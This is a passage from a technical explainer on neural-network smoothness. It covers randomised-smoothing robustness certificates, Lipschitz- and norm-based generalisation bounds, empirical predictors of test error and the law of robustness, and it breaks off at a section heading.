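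A single Lipschitz constant for ĥ gives a loose bound where ĥ is near 0 or 1, because Φ is steep only in the middle and almost flat where its value is near 0 or 1. Salman and colleagues therefore apply Φ⁻¹ to the averaged function and prove that Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for noise with unit variance, or 1/σ for noise with standard deviation σ. Among all functions h with a given average at x, the average changes fastest for a step function whose boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to the direction of movement. For that function, Φ⁻¹(ĥ) is a straight line with slope 1/σ along that direction, so no other function can exceed this slope. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) contains a separate proof of the same result.

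### The certified radius

Let the network label a share p_A of the noisy copies "cat" and a share p_B with the second most common label, "dog". A perturbation of length r lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most r/σ. "Cat" therefore keeps its lead as long as 2r/σ is smaller than the difference between them, which gives the certified radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

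With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two transformed values are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.64. The same reasoning applied to the untransformed shares gives a radius of 0.25 with the constant √(2/π), and 0.50 with the halved constant. The transformed version gains most when the vote is nearly unanimous, because its radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1, whereas the radius from the constant √(2/π) never exceeds 0.63σ.

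Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the two shares alone. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier gives the same shares at the original input, but the top class no longer wins the vote at the perturbed input. When the base classifier is linear, R equals the distance from the input to the decision boundary.

With two classes, the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the formula of Ford and colleagues with p_A = 1 − μ. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 gives a distance of 0.23 in both cases. For the original network, this is an estimate of how far away the nearest adversarial example lies, assuming a flat boundary, while for the vote it is a guarantee that no adversarial example lies closer. The guarantee applies only to the voting procedure, and the original network may remain as steep and as easy to fool as before.

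A smoother base network can still improve the certificate. In the worst case, h jumps from 0 to 1, which a function with a small Lipschitz constant can't do. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) shows that a small Lipschitz constant also makes the average over noise smoother and the certified radius larger. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) also derives a sharper local bound for the transformed average.

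### Sampling and accuracy

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so researchers estimate it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A. They allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Certifying one image on a single graphics card took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet.

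The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, we can conclude only that p_A is above about 0.99993, which certifies a radius of 3.8σ. With 100 copies, the maximum is 1.5σ, so a thousand times as much computation raises the maximum only by a factor of about 2.5.

Predicting a label without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image and reached 65% accuracy, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, the abstention rate fell to 1%. An attacker can also make the vote close, so that the classifier abstains rather than giving a different label.

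The noise level σ is a compromise, because more noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, the best σ for a radius of 0.5 was 0.25, which gave 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy. For a radius of 3, the best σ was 1.0, which gave 44% clean accuracy and 12% certified accuracy. The noise is also far larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.25, its typical length is 97, about 200 times the radius of 0.5.

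An ordinary network fails on such noisy images because it wasn't trained on any, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks with noise of the same σ. Salman and colleagues added adversarial training. At each step, they searched for a perturbation that lowered the average probability of the correct class over several noisy copies of the image, then trained on noisy copies of the perturbed image. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy from 43% to 58% at a radius of 0.5, and from 22% to 38% at a radius of 1. Certified radii were smaller when the training attack targeted the base network without averaging over noise.

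Brau and colleagues argue that the computation it requires and its probabilistic guarantee seriously limit the use of randomised smoothing, and they favour networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound. However, the smoothing results from 2019 still have higher certified accuracy than those Hu and colleagues report for such networks from 2025 and 2026.

| Data and Euclidean radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
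|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.0 | Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 57% | 37% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | LipNeXt (2026) | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.435 | Smoothing, Salman and colleagues (2019) | 86.2% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.42 | BRONet with generated images (2025) | 87.2% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.42 | LipNeXt with generated images (2026) | 92.7% | 55.8% |

The comparison is inexact because Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet images, which leaves an uncertainty of about 2 percentage points, and the methods used different extra training data. But smoothing leads by almost 15 points on ImageNet, and it did so with an ordinary 50-layer network, compared with LipNeXt's 2 billion parameters. LipNeXt has higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its certificate takes much less computation, which probably makes it the better choice for a system that must certify every input in real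 time.

### Per-pixel bounds and other kinds of noise

For CIFAR-10, √d is only 55, so dividing the Euclidean radius by √d still leaves a useful guarantee against changes to every pixel. The 68.2% in the table also holds for changes of up to 2/255 in every value, and Salman and colleagues report that this beat the best earlier certified result of 63.8%.

On ImageNet, the same conversion turns a Euclidean radius of about 1.5 into only 1/255, and they certified 38.2% of images at that size. The usual attack size of 4/255 would require a Euclidean radius of 6.1. With 100,000 samples, certifying that radius requires σ to be at least 1.6, and accuracy was already much lower at σ = 1. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) accordingly say that smoothing suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

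Higher resolution doesn't necessarily make this worse. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same picture stays recognisable under more noise, because neighbouring pixels share much of the same information. If we enlarge a picture from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels, averaging each block of 16 pixels reduces the noise fourfold, so we can use about four times the σ. The Euclidean radius and √d then both grow fourfold, and the per-pixel guarantee stays about the same. The number of pixels alone therefore doesn't explain why the guarantee is small.

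Other noise distributions protect against other kinds of change. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) proves that if the noise for each input value is drawn uniformly between −λ and λ, the averaged function has a Lipschitz constant of 1/(2λ), with the perturbation measured as the sum of its absolute changes. This is because the noisy copies of an image fill a cube with sides of length 2λ, and changing one input value by t shifts the cube by t, so a fraction t/(2λ) of it no longer overlaps with the original. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that allow larger changes in some directions than in others, and several negative results for smoothing.

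The proof for Gaussian noise requires only a function with values between 0 and 1, so it also applies to outputs other than class labels. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) defines such a function for any feature encoder, a robustness score, and averages it over Gaussian noise. It proves that Φ⁻¹ of the averaged score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. This extends smoothing to the kind of output that a teacher passes to a student. But the guarantee again covers an average over noise, so it does not protect a student that learns from the encoder's features on single images.

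## How does smoothness enter generalisation bounds?

A generalisation bound guarantees that, with high probability over the choice of training set, a network's error on new data exceeds its training error by at most a stated amount. In the best-known bounds, this amount depends on the ratio of an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant to its output margin, so the ratio that limits adversarial examples also limits the generalisation gap. But a smooth function can still memorise random labels if the data points are far enough apart, so each proof also needs another condition, such as low-dimensional data or weights with a limited norm. For networks of realistic size, many of these bounds are far above 100% error.

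### Dividing up the inputs

The simplest argument is that a new photograph close to a training photograph, with the same label, should have a similar loss. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, turned this into a theorem. Divide the possible inputs into small cells before seeing the training data, and split each cell by label, so that one cell might contain the cat photographs from one small region. Let K be the number of cells, and suppose the loss at any training example differs by at most ε from the loss anywhere else in its cell. If the loss lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ over n training examples,

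gap ≤ ε + M · √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

The first term covers differences within a cell, and the second covers the possibility that the training set has too many examples from some cells and too few from others. With 50,000 examples, 1,000 cells, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.17.

Smoothness allows larger cells. If no training example lies within a distance γ of the decision boundary, the network gives one label throughout any cell of diameter just under γ that contains a training example, so ε is 0. The margin certificate gives such a γ, and halving L doubles it. Doubling the width of the cells in each of d dimensions divides their number by 2^d.

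The same exponent makes the bound useless for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and splitting the range of each in half already gives 2^3,072 cells, or about 10^925. The cells are still far too large: their diameter is about 28 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. With this split, ten classes and 50,000 examples, the second term stays below 1 only if an image has at most 11 pixel values.

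The cells only need to cover inputs that can occur. If photographs lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension of that surface rather than with the number of pixels. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) derives a version of the bound that depends on the training examples, and reports that it is exponentially better on common datasets. But *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that this improvement doesn't change the role of ε, so the network still has to be smooth within each cell.

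Xu and Mannor also prove that a weaker form of their condition is necessary and sufficient for an algorithm to generalise as its training set grows. The stronger form, with fixed cells and a fixed ε, is sufficient but not necessary. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* notes that a model can generalise well even if the algorithm that produced it is not robust in this sense.

### Fitting random signs

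Another approach is to ask how well a family of functions could fit pure noise. Attach a random sign, +1 or −1, to each of m training inputs, and find the function in the family whose outputs agree best with the signs. The Rademacher complexity of the family is the average, over random signs, of

the largest value of (1/m) · Σ σ_i g(x_i) over all functions g in the family,

where σ_i is the sign attached to input x_i. A family with only one function has complexity 0, because the signs cancel on average. A family of functions with outputs between −1 and 1 that can fit every pattern of signs has complexity 1.

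For losses between 0 and 1, the gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses plus 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). The second term is 1.8 percentage points for m = 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05. By the contraction lemma, if the loss changes by at most c times the change in the network's score, the complexity of the losses is at most c times that of the scores. Here c is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, not of the network.

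The output margin enters the bound through the Lipschitz constant of the loss. A two-class loss can be 1 when the margin is zero or negative, 0 when it is at least γ, and linear in between. Its slope is at most 1/γ in magnitude, so a larger γ gives a smaller bound, but more correctly classified training examples then have a nonzero loss.

Linear scores are a simple example of how the bound depends on L. Let the family contain every score w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ L, and let every input have length at most B. If each input is multiplied by its random sign, the best fit to the signs is L times the length of the average of the results. Random signs mostly cancel, so this average has a typical length of at most B/√m, and the complexity is at most LB/√m. The gap is then at most 2LB/(γ√m) plus the 1.8 percentage points. For L = 1, B = 1, γ = 0.1 and m = 50,000 examples, the first term is 8.9 percentage points.

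The survey by Luo and colleagues states a similar result for networks in general, with a gap proportional to the Lipschitz constant K. However, its derivation appears to lose the dependence on sample size. It starts with a sum of randomly signed pixel values, then replaces each term with its absolute value. The terms can no longer cancel, so their average doesn't shrink as the number of training images grows. The result is √2·K times the largest sum of absolute pixel values in any one image. For a CIFAR-10 image with an average pixel value of 0.5, this is more than 2,000K, which can't serve as a bound on an error rate.

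No argument based on L alone can give the same 1/√m rate for all Lipschitz functions. A function with constant L can take the value h or −h at each training point, in any pattern, as long as the points are at least 2h/L apart. For example, on the CIFAR-10 training images that Yang and colleagues labelled at random, a score with a max-norm constant of only 16 can equal 1 on one class and −1 on the others. Halving the largest h that the function can fit requires points twice as close together, and therefore about 2^d times as many. This is the same exponential growth as in the cell argument, and avoiding it requires a smaller family than all functions with constant L.

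### The spectrally normalised margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, restrict the family by limiting the weights. For a ReLU network with ℓ layers, they prove that with high probability the error on new data is at most

(share of training examples with margin ≤ γ) + C · (B/√n) · (R/γ),

plus a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/n). B is the root-mean-square length of the training inputs, and C stands for constants and logarithms, including the logarithm of the largest layer width. The bound holds for every γ at once, so we can choose γ after training. It has no explicit dependence on the number of classes.

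R is the spectral complexity:

R = s_1 · s_2 · … · s_ℓ · ((b_1/s_1)^(2/3) + … + (b_ℓ/s_ℓ)^(2/3))^(3/2).

Here s_i is the spectral norm of layer i's weight matrix, so the first factor is the product bound on L, which can be far larger than L. b_i is the sum of the lengths of the neurons' incoming weight vectors after subtracting a fixed reference matrix from the layer's weights. The reference can be zero for a plain network or the identity matrix for a residual one, but we must choose it without looking at the training data.

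*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) stresses that the bound must include this product to remain valid when we rescale the weights. Multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies both R and γ by 10, so the bound stays the same.

Multiplying the layers' spectral norms makes the bound very sensitive to depth. Ten layers of norm 1.1 contribute a factor of only 2.6, but 50 such layers contribute 117. Ten layers of norm 2 contribute 1,024. Because the bound shrinks as 1/√n, compensating for a factor of 2.6 takes about 7 times as much data, and a factor of 1,024 takes about a million times as much.

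Even if every spectral norm is 1, the second factor can make the bound large. Suppose ten layers of 1,000 neurons all have orthogonal weight matrices and the reference is zero. Each neuron's weight vector has length 1, so each b_i is 1,000 and R is about 31,600. For inputs of length 1, a margin of 1 and 50,000 examples, R/(γ√n) is 141 before we include C. Reducing it to 1 would take a billion examples.

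Orthogonal layers therefore make this bound large, although they are the best choice for robustness certificates. They preserve every direction, which gives b_i/s_i its largest possible value. If all 1,000 neurons in each layer responded equally to a single direction, b_i would be about 32 and R would be 1,000. A better reference can also reduce the bound. If training moves the layers only slightly from a reference fixed in advance, the b_i are small even when the matrices are orthogonal.

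The proof again uses a finite covering, but it covers networks instead of inputs. Bartlett and colleagues approximate each layer's weight matrix by a member of a finite list. Replacing one matrix introduces a small error, and each later layer multiplies that error by at most its own spectral norm, which is why the product of spectral norms appears in the bound. The list's length depends on the norms of the weights and only logarithmically on the width, so it doesn't grow exponentially with the number of pixels. A standard integral then converts this length into a bound on the Rademacher complexity.

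They also prove a lower bound: for the family of all ReLU networks whose product of spectral norms is at most r, the Rademacher complexity is at least a constant times rB/√n. (The printed theorem omits a division by n that its definition of complexity requires.) The family includes networks whose layers line up perfectly, so no proof that covers the whole family can avoid the product. A better bound has to use some further property of trained networks.

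### Adding noise to the weights

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) proves a similar bound using PAC-Bayes theory. This theory compares two probability distributions over networks: one around the trained network, and a prior chosen before seeing the data. The generalisation gap, averaged over the first distribution, is at most of order √(KL/m), where KL is the KL divergence of the first distribution from the prior and m is the number of training examples.

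Suppose both clouds are Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every weight, with the prior centred at zero and the trained cloud at the weights w. The KL divergence is then ‖w‖²/(2σ²). The bound is therefore smaller for a network that tolerates more noise in its weights. To transfer the guarantee from the cloud to the trained network, Neyshabur and colleagues require that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every output by less than γ/4 on all inputs of length at most B. The gap between any two class outputs then shrinks by less than γ/2.

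How much noise satisfies this condition depends on the spectral norms. If U_i is the change to layer i and its spectral norm is at most s_i/ℓ, the output changes by at most

e · B · (s_1 · … · s_ℓ) · (‖U_1‖/s_1 + … + ‖U_ℓ‖/s_ℓ),

where e is about 2.72. Suppose we change each of ten layers by 1% of its spectral norm. The output then moves by at most 0.7B if the layers have norm 1.1, and by at most 278B if they have norm 2. Choosing the largest σ that this formula allows gives a bound on the gap of order

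(B/(γ√m)) · ℓ · √(h ln(ℓh)) · (s_1 · … · s_ℓ) · √(F_1²/s_1² + … + F_ℓ²/s_ℓ²),

where h is the largest layer width and F_i is the Frobenius norm of layer i.

For the ten orthogonal layers, this again gives about 31,600 times B/(γ√m), apart from the logarithm. The allowed noise is about 0.07% of the size of a typical weight. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that Bartlett and colleagues' revised bound is never worse than theirs, though their own proof is simpler. They also compare their bound with a classical one based mainly on the number of parameters, which gives ℓh, or 10,000, in place of 31,600. Even if the product and margin are as favourable as possible, the norm-based bound is tighter only when each F_i is well below √(h/ℓ)·s_i, meaning that a few directions dominate each layer.

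Two networks can be equally smooth in the input but differ in how stable they are to noise in the weights. For example, the functions 1,000 · 0.001 · x and 1 · 1 · x both have slope 1, but adding 0.01 to the second weight raises the first function's slope to 11 and the other's to only 1.01. Neyshabur and colleagues deal with this by first rescaling the layers to have equal spectral norms, which leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged.

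The weight noise in a PAC-Bayes bound can also be chosen by numerical optimisation instead of a worst-case formula. Dziugaite and Roy did this in 2017 and obtained a guarantee below 100% error on MNIST. Their method measures how much the loss rises under the noise, so it avoids the product of spectral norms, but it gives less information about which property of the network makes the bound small.

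### Noise that dies out between layers

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, start from the observation that a network with few parameters can't memorise much. Suppose we can replace a trained network f with a compressed network g that has q parameters, each with at most r possible values, and whose outputs stay within γ of f's on the training set. With high probability, the error of g on new data is then at most

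(share of training examples on which f has margin ≤ γ) + O(√(q ln r / m)).

With 50,000 examples and 16 possible values per parameter, the square root is 0.74 for 10,000 parameters and 0.17 for 500. The bound therefore depends on how far we can compress the network before its outputs change too much.

One way to compress a layer is to delete the small singular values of its matrix, which correspond to directions that the matrix barely stretches. If we assume that every later layer amplifies the resulting error as much as its spectral norm allows, we recover the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues. Arora and colleagues show that this assumption is much too pessimistic. They added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer at a time in VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The noise was 10% as long as the layer's normal input, and the relative error fell rapidly as the noise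 passed through the later layers.

For example, suppose a layer with 1,000 inputs has a weight matrix that stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and multiplies all the others by 0.1. If the signal lies along the first direction, it grows tenfold. Random noise spreads over all 1,000 directions, so most of it shrinks, and noise that was 10% of the signal's length before the layer is about 0.3% of it afterwards. If the signal lies along one of the other directions, it shrinks tenfold, and the same noise ends up at about 33% of the signal's length.

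Arora and colleagues define noise sensitivity to capture this. For unit-variance Gaussian noise multiplied by the length of x, the expected squared error of a matrix A, relative to the squared length of its output, is exactly

‖A‖_F² · ‖x‖² / ‖Ax‖².

A low value means the signal lies along the directions that the matrix stretches most. Arora and colleagues measure this for each layer on the training examples, along with related quantities for groups of layers, and use the results to decide how far to compress each layer. The compression errors behave like random noise, so the later layers mostly suppress them. They report bounds orders of magnitude better than earlier ones. These bounds also improve on counting parameters, which the earlier margin bounds did not.

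This kind of stability differs from a small L in three ways. The noise enters at hidden layers as well as at the input. Its direction is random, whereas L depends on the worst direction. Noise sensitivity also measures the error relative to the signal, so it can be low even for a layer with a large spectral norm. In the example above, the layer's Lipschitz constant is 10, and the later shrinking does not reduce an adversarial perturbation along the first direction. A network can therefore suppress random noise between its layers, which makes it easy to compress, and still have many adversarial examples.

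The theorem also guarantees the accuracy of the compressed network g, not of the original f, because it compares the two only on the training set. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended the framework to the original network.

### Stable training and small input gradients

None of these bounds explains why training would find a smooth network. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) proposes a mechanism based on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each training step from a small random batch of examples.

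Suppose a model has a single weight w and one training example, and its output changes at rate a as w changes. Near a perfect fit at w = 0, the squared-error loss is a²w²/2, and a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηa². If a² exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training moves away from the solution. At a learning rate of 0.1, only solutions with a² of at most 20 are stable.

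Ma and Ying extend this to many weights and to random batches of size b. If a solution is stable in the k-th moments of the weights' distance from it, then for every weight, a^(2k) averaged over the training examples is at most 2^k · b^(k−1) / η^k. For k = 1 this is again 2/η. For k = 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the limit on the average fourth power is 400 with one example per batch and 8,000 with 20. The limit is tighter for small batches because a single steep example can dominate a step.

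So far this limits the gradient with respect to the weights. The link to the input comes from the first layer, which multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W_1. A small change in x has the same effect on the layer's output as a suitable small change in W_1. It follows that

‖gradient with respect to x‖ ≤ (‖W_1‖/‖x‖) · ‖gradient with respect to W_1‖.

If ‖W_1‖ is 2, ‖x‖ is 10 and the gradient with respect to W_1 has length 5, the input gradient has length at most 2 × 5/10 = 1. This bound turns stability to weight changes into smoothness at the training inputs, which the PAC-Bayes argument does not do.

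The inequality could be useless if the norm of W_1 grew without limit, as rescaling a ReLU network allows. Ma and Ying argue that gradient descent keeps the layers roughly balanced. In a fully connected network trained on FashionMNIST, the norm of W_1 rose from 1.03 to 2.26 in the first 20,000 steps and only to 2.27 by step 50,000. They also found a strong correlation between weight gradients and input gradients across many solutions for this network and for an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10. Both gradients tended to be smaller with larger learning rates and smaller batches.

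The experiments are stronger evidence for the mechanism than the size of the bound. The limit of 2/η applies to each weight separately, so in a network with a million weights and a learning rate of 0.1, the average squared weight gradient can be as large as 20 million. With the same ‖W_1‖ of 2 and inputs of length 10, the input gradient could then be about 900. Higher values of k reduce the dependence on the number of weights but require a stronger form of stability.

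To get from small gradients at the training inputs to a bound on new data, Ma and Ying need several more assumptions. The network must have a single output, use squared error and fit every training example exactly. Its gradient with respect to the weights must not rise sharply when the weights change a little. Both the network and the true function must be bounded, and the true function must have a bounded slope. Finally, all but a fraction ε of new inputs must lie within a distance δ of a training input. The expected squared error on new data is then at most of order

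n^(1/k) · δ² + ε · M²,

where M is the limit on the size of both functions.

The last assumption has the same problem as dividing inputs into cells. If the data fill D dimensions, the distance δ to the nearest training input shrinks only as about n^(−1/D), so the first term vanishes with more data only if D is less than 2k. For example, data on a 30-dimensional surface would need stability in the 16th moments. The assumption of an exact fit also excludes ordinary classifiers, because their cross-entropy loss never reaches zero.

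## Does a network's smoothness predict how well it generalises?

Among networks trained in similar ways, those with smaller Jacobian norms near the data tend to make fewer errors on new data. Products of weight norms are much worse predictors, and are often larger for networks that generalise better. A theorem called the law of robustness shows that a network which fits noisy labels too closely must have a large Lipschitz constant, unless it has far more parameters than training examples. But the law applies only to networks that have already overfitted, so it can't be used to predict which networks will generalise.

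### Measured slopes and test error

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), Novak, Bahri and colleagues measured the Jacobian norms of trained image classifiers and found that the norm can predict generalisation in many settings. The norm also varies drastically with how close the input is to the training data, so it matters where the norm is measured.

Novak and colleagues also connected the Jacobian norm to the cross-entropy loss, and found that the norm can be informative even for a single test image. The case of two classes shows why. If the network gives "cat" a probability p, the slope of p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the gap between the two logits. If that gap has slope 5, the slope of p is 0.23 when the gap is 3 (p = 0.95) and 1.25 when the gap is 0 (p = 0.5). Near the decision boundary, the probability is therefore steeper and the expected loss is higher,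 and we can measure the slope without knowing the correct label.

The same formula shows two limitations of this measure. A cat that the network confidently labels "dog", with a gap of −3, has the same slope of 0.23 as a cat it labels correctly with a gap of 3, although the loss is 3.05 instead of 0.05. Multiplying all the logits by 10 reduces the slope at a gap of 3 to practically zero without changing any label. Comparing networks by the norm of the probabilities' Jacobian is therefore fair only if their confidence is similar.

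Weight norms have been worse predictors of generalisation. *Fantastic generalization measures and where to find them*, a large 2019 study by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, evaluated more than forty complexity measures. According to von Berg and colleagues, many of the norm-based measures did not correlate with generalisation, and often the correlation was negative. Apart from measures related to optimisation, the margin was one of the few measures that correlated consistently.

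The product of the layers' spectral norms would rank networks exactly as L does if it overestimated L by the same factor for every network, but the factor varies. In Khromov and Singh's ResNet50, for example, the product grew far faster during training than the largest measured Jacobian norm did. The measured Jacobian avoids this problem because it reflects how the layers combine.

Width may explain some of the negative correlations. A square layer with h neurons has a Frobenius norm of about √(2h) under a standard initialisation, which is 16 for 128 neurons and 64 for 2,048. Wider networks often generalise better, but a measure that rises with this norm rates them as worse.

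In Yang and colleagues' measurements, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were far smoother than the standard network but had larger generalisation gaps. A relationship between smoothness and generalisation that holds for one training method can therefore reverse when we compare different methods.

### An objection to uniform bounds

Another problem with the bounds based on weight norms is that they are uniform, meaning that they limit the gap for every network in a family at once. Nagarajan and Kolter argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that such bounds may be unable to explain why deep networks generalise. As von Berg and colleagues summarise the argument, stochastic gradient descent finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have tiny fluctuations, which are enough to ruin a uniform bound.

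For example, suppose each input has one signal coordinate, equal to 0.07 or −0.07 depending on its label, and 10,000 random coordinates that form a vector of length about 1. We train a linear classifier on 100 examples by multiplying each input by its label, +1 or −1, and adding up the results to get the weights. On a new input, the signal contributes about 0.49 to the score in the correct direction, while the random coordinates contribute about 0.1 in either direction, so the classifier gets almost every new input right.

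Now suppose we reverse the sign of every random coordinate in the training set. Each input's own random part was added into the classifier, so it now contributes −1. The total is about −0.5, and the classifier gets all 100 examples wrong. The reversed set was just as likely to be drawn as the original, so a uniform bound has to cover the classifier's performance on it too. The classifier's error is 100% on the reversed set and almost zero on new data, so the bound must be close to 100%, even though the classifier generalises almost perfectly from its real training set.

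Restricting the family to classifiers that training is likely to produce doesn't help, because this classifier is one of them. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity have the same problem, since they limit how far test error can be above or below training error. A measured correlation between smoothness and generalisation avoids this problem, but it may not hold for the next network.

### The law of robustness

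Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, start from overfitting and ask how smooth an overfitted network can be. Suppose each label is a number between −1 and 1, made up of a true value that depends on the input and random noise with variance σ². Even a perfect predictor then has a mean squared error of σ² on new data. A network whose training error is σ² − ε has fitted some of the noise. With high probability over the choice of n training examples, every such network satisfies

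L ≥ C · (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

where d is the number of input dimensions, p is the number of parameters, and C hides constants and logarithms.

MNIST has n = 60,000 training examples, each with d = 784 pixels. For a network with p parameters, √(nd/p) is 28 when p equals n, about 4 when p is 3 million, and 1 when p is about 47 million, which is nd. Fitting the examples at all takes roughly n parameters, so fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many.

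The theorem requires the labels to contain real noise, because otherwise a smooth function might fit them all. It also requires that a small change in the parameters changes the outputs only by a limited amount, and that the parameters aren't extremely large. Without a limit on their size, a single parameter with enough digits could encode a whole list of functions, and counting parameters would be meaningless.

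The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. This means that for any function f with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by at least t is at most

2 · exp(−d · t² / (2cL²)),

where c is a constant of the distribution. Points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy this, as do Gaussian points with a typical length of 1. If d is 784 and c is 1, a function with L = 1 has a chance below 10^−42 of being 0.5 or more from its average. At L = 28 the bound is above 1 and excludes nothing.

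The guarantee is weaker for very deep networks, because the general bound for a network with D layers is √(nd/(Dp)), again up to logarithmic factors. Bubeck and Sellke show that this dependence on depth almost disappears if the product of the layers' spectral norms stays moderate. That product predicts generalisation poorly, but it is still useful in this proof, where it appears only inside a logarithm.

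### Why smooth functions struggle to fit noise

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are +1 or −1 at random and the network must match them exactly. A function f chosen before we see the data has an average at least 1 away from one of the two labels. By isoperimetry, the probability that f equals that label at a given point is of order exp(−d/L²), leaving out constants. About half of the n training points have that label, and the points are independent, so the probability that f fits all of them is of order exp(−nd/L²).

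If the family contains N functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times as large. This stays tiny unless ln N is at least of order nd/L². Networks with p parameters form an infinite family, but rounding each parameter to one of k values changes the outputs little and leaves k^p networks, so ln N = p · ln k. Fitting the labels therefore requires p · ln k to be at least of order nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

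For labels that are only partly noise, Bubeck and Sellke expand the squared error to show that if the training error is below σ² − ε, the average of f(x_i) times the noise z_i must be at least ε/4. The function therefore has to correlate with the noise, and the rest of the proof is the same. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence*, rework the proof as a bias-variance decomposition. Their version covers networks with several outputs and a wider family of losses, including cross-entropy.

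The law is nearly the best possible. For points spread over a sphere, any two training points are almost certainly at least 1 apart unless n is enormous. We can therefore place a bump at each point whose height equals the point's label and which falls to zero before reaching any other training point. The sum of these bumps fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of order 1. Storing d coordinates and one label per point takes n(d + 1) parameters, or about 47.1 million for MNIST's n and d. With fewer parameters, we can project the points onto p/n dimensions and use the same construction. The constant then rises to about √(nd/p), which is close to the law's lower bound.

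Bubeck and Sellke also considered whether distillation could compress a large smooth network into a small smooth one. The law still applies to the small network, and the size of the large one improves the limit only by a logarithmic factor. This assumes that the small network fits the original noisy labels with error below the noise level. A small network that learns only the large-scale pattern in the large one's outputs may never fit the labels that closely.

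### What a lower bound on L leaves open

The sum of bumps is very smooth and fits its training data perfectly, but it does not generalise. A new point on the sphere is almost certainly at least 1 away from every training point, so the function returns 0 for it, whatever its label.

A second function follows the true relationship between inputs and labels, which we assume is smooth, except for an extremely narrow spike at each training point to match its noisy label. If the spikes have a radius of 0.001, its Lipschitz constant can be in the thousands. But new points almost never land on a spike, so the error on new data is practically σ², the lowest possible. Both functions have zero training error, and the second generalises far better even though it is thousands of times steeper.

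The law is consistent with both examples because it limits only L, the steepest slope anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. The Jacobian norms that Novak and colleagues measured describe slopes at typical inputs, so the law doesn't explain why those norms predict test error.

The law also doesn't cover networks that don't fit the noise. If training stops once the training error reaches σ², the lower bound no longer applies. Bubeck and Sellke point out that Rice, Wong and Kolter had already found experimentally that early stopping works in adversarial training.

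Bubeck and Sellke also prove that, under isoperimetry, the generalisation gap is at most of order L√(p/(nd)), apart from logarithms and a term that shrinks with n. Counting parameters alone gives √(p/n), so smoothness improves the bound by a factor of √d/L. With 470,000 parameters, L = 1 and the dimensions of MNIST, the first expression is 0.1 and the second is 2.8. Their law of robustness follows from the first bound. A network's error on new data can't be below σ², so a network with training error σ² − ε has a gap of at least ε, and L must be large enough for the bound to allow that gap.

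### Comparing the law with trained networks

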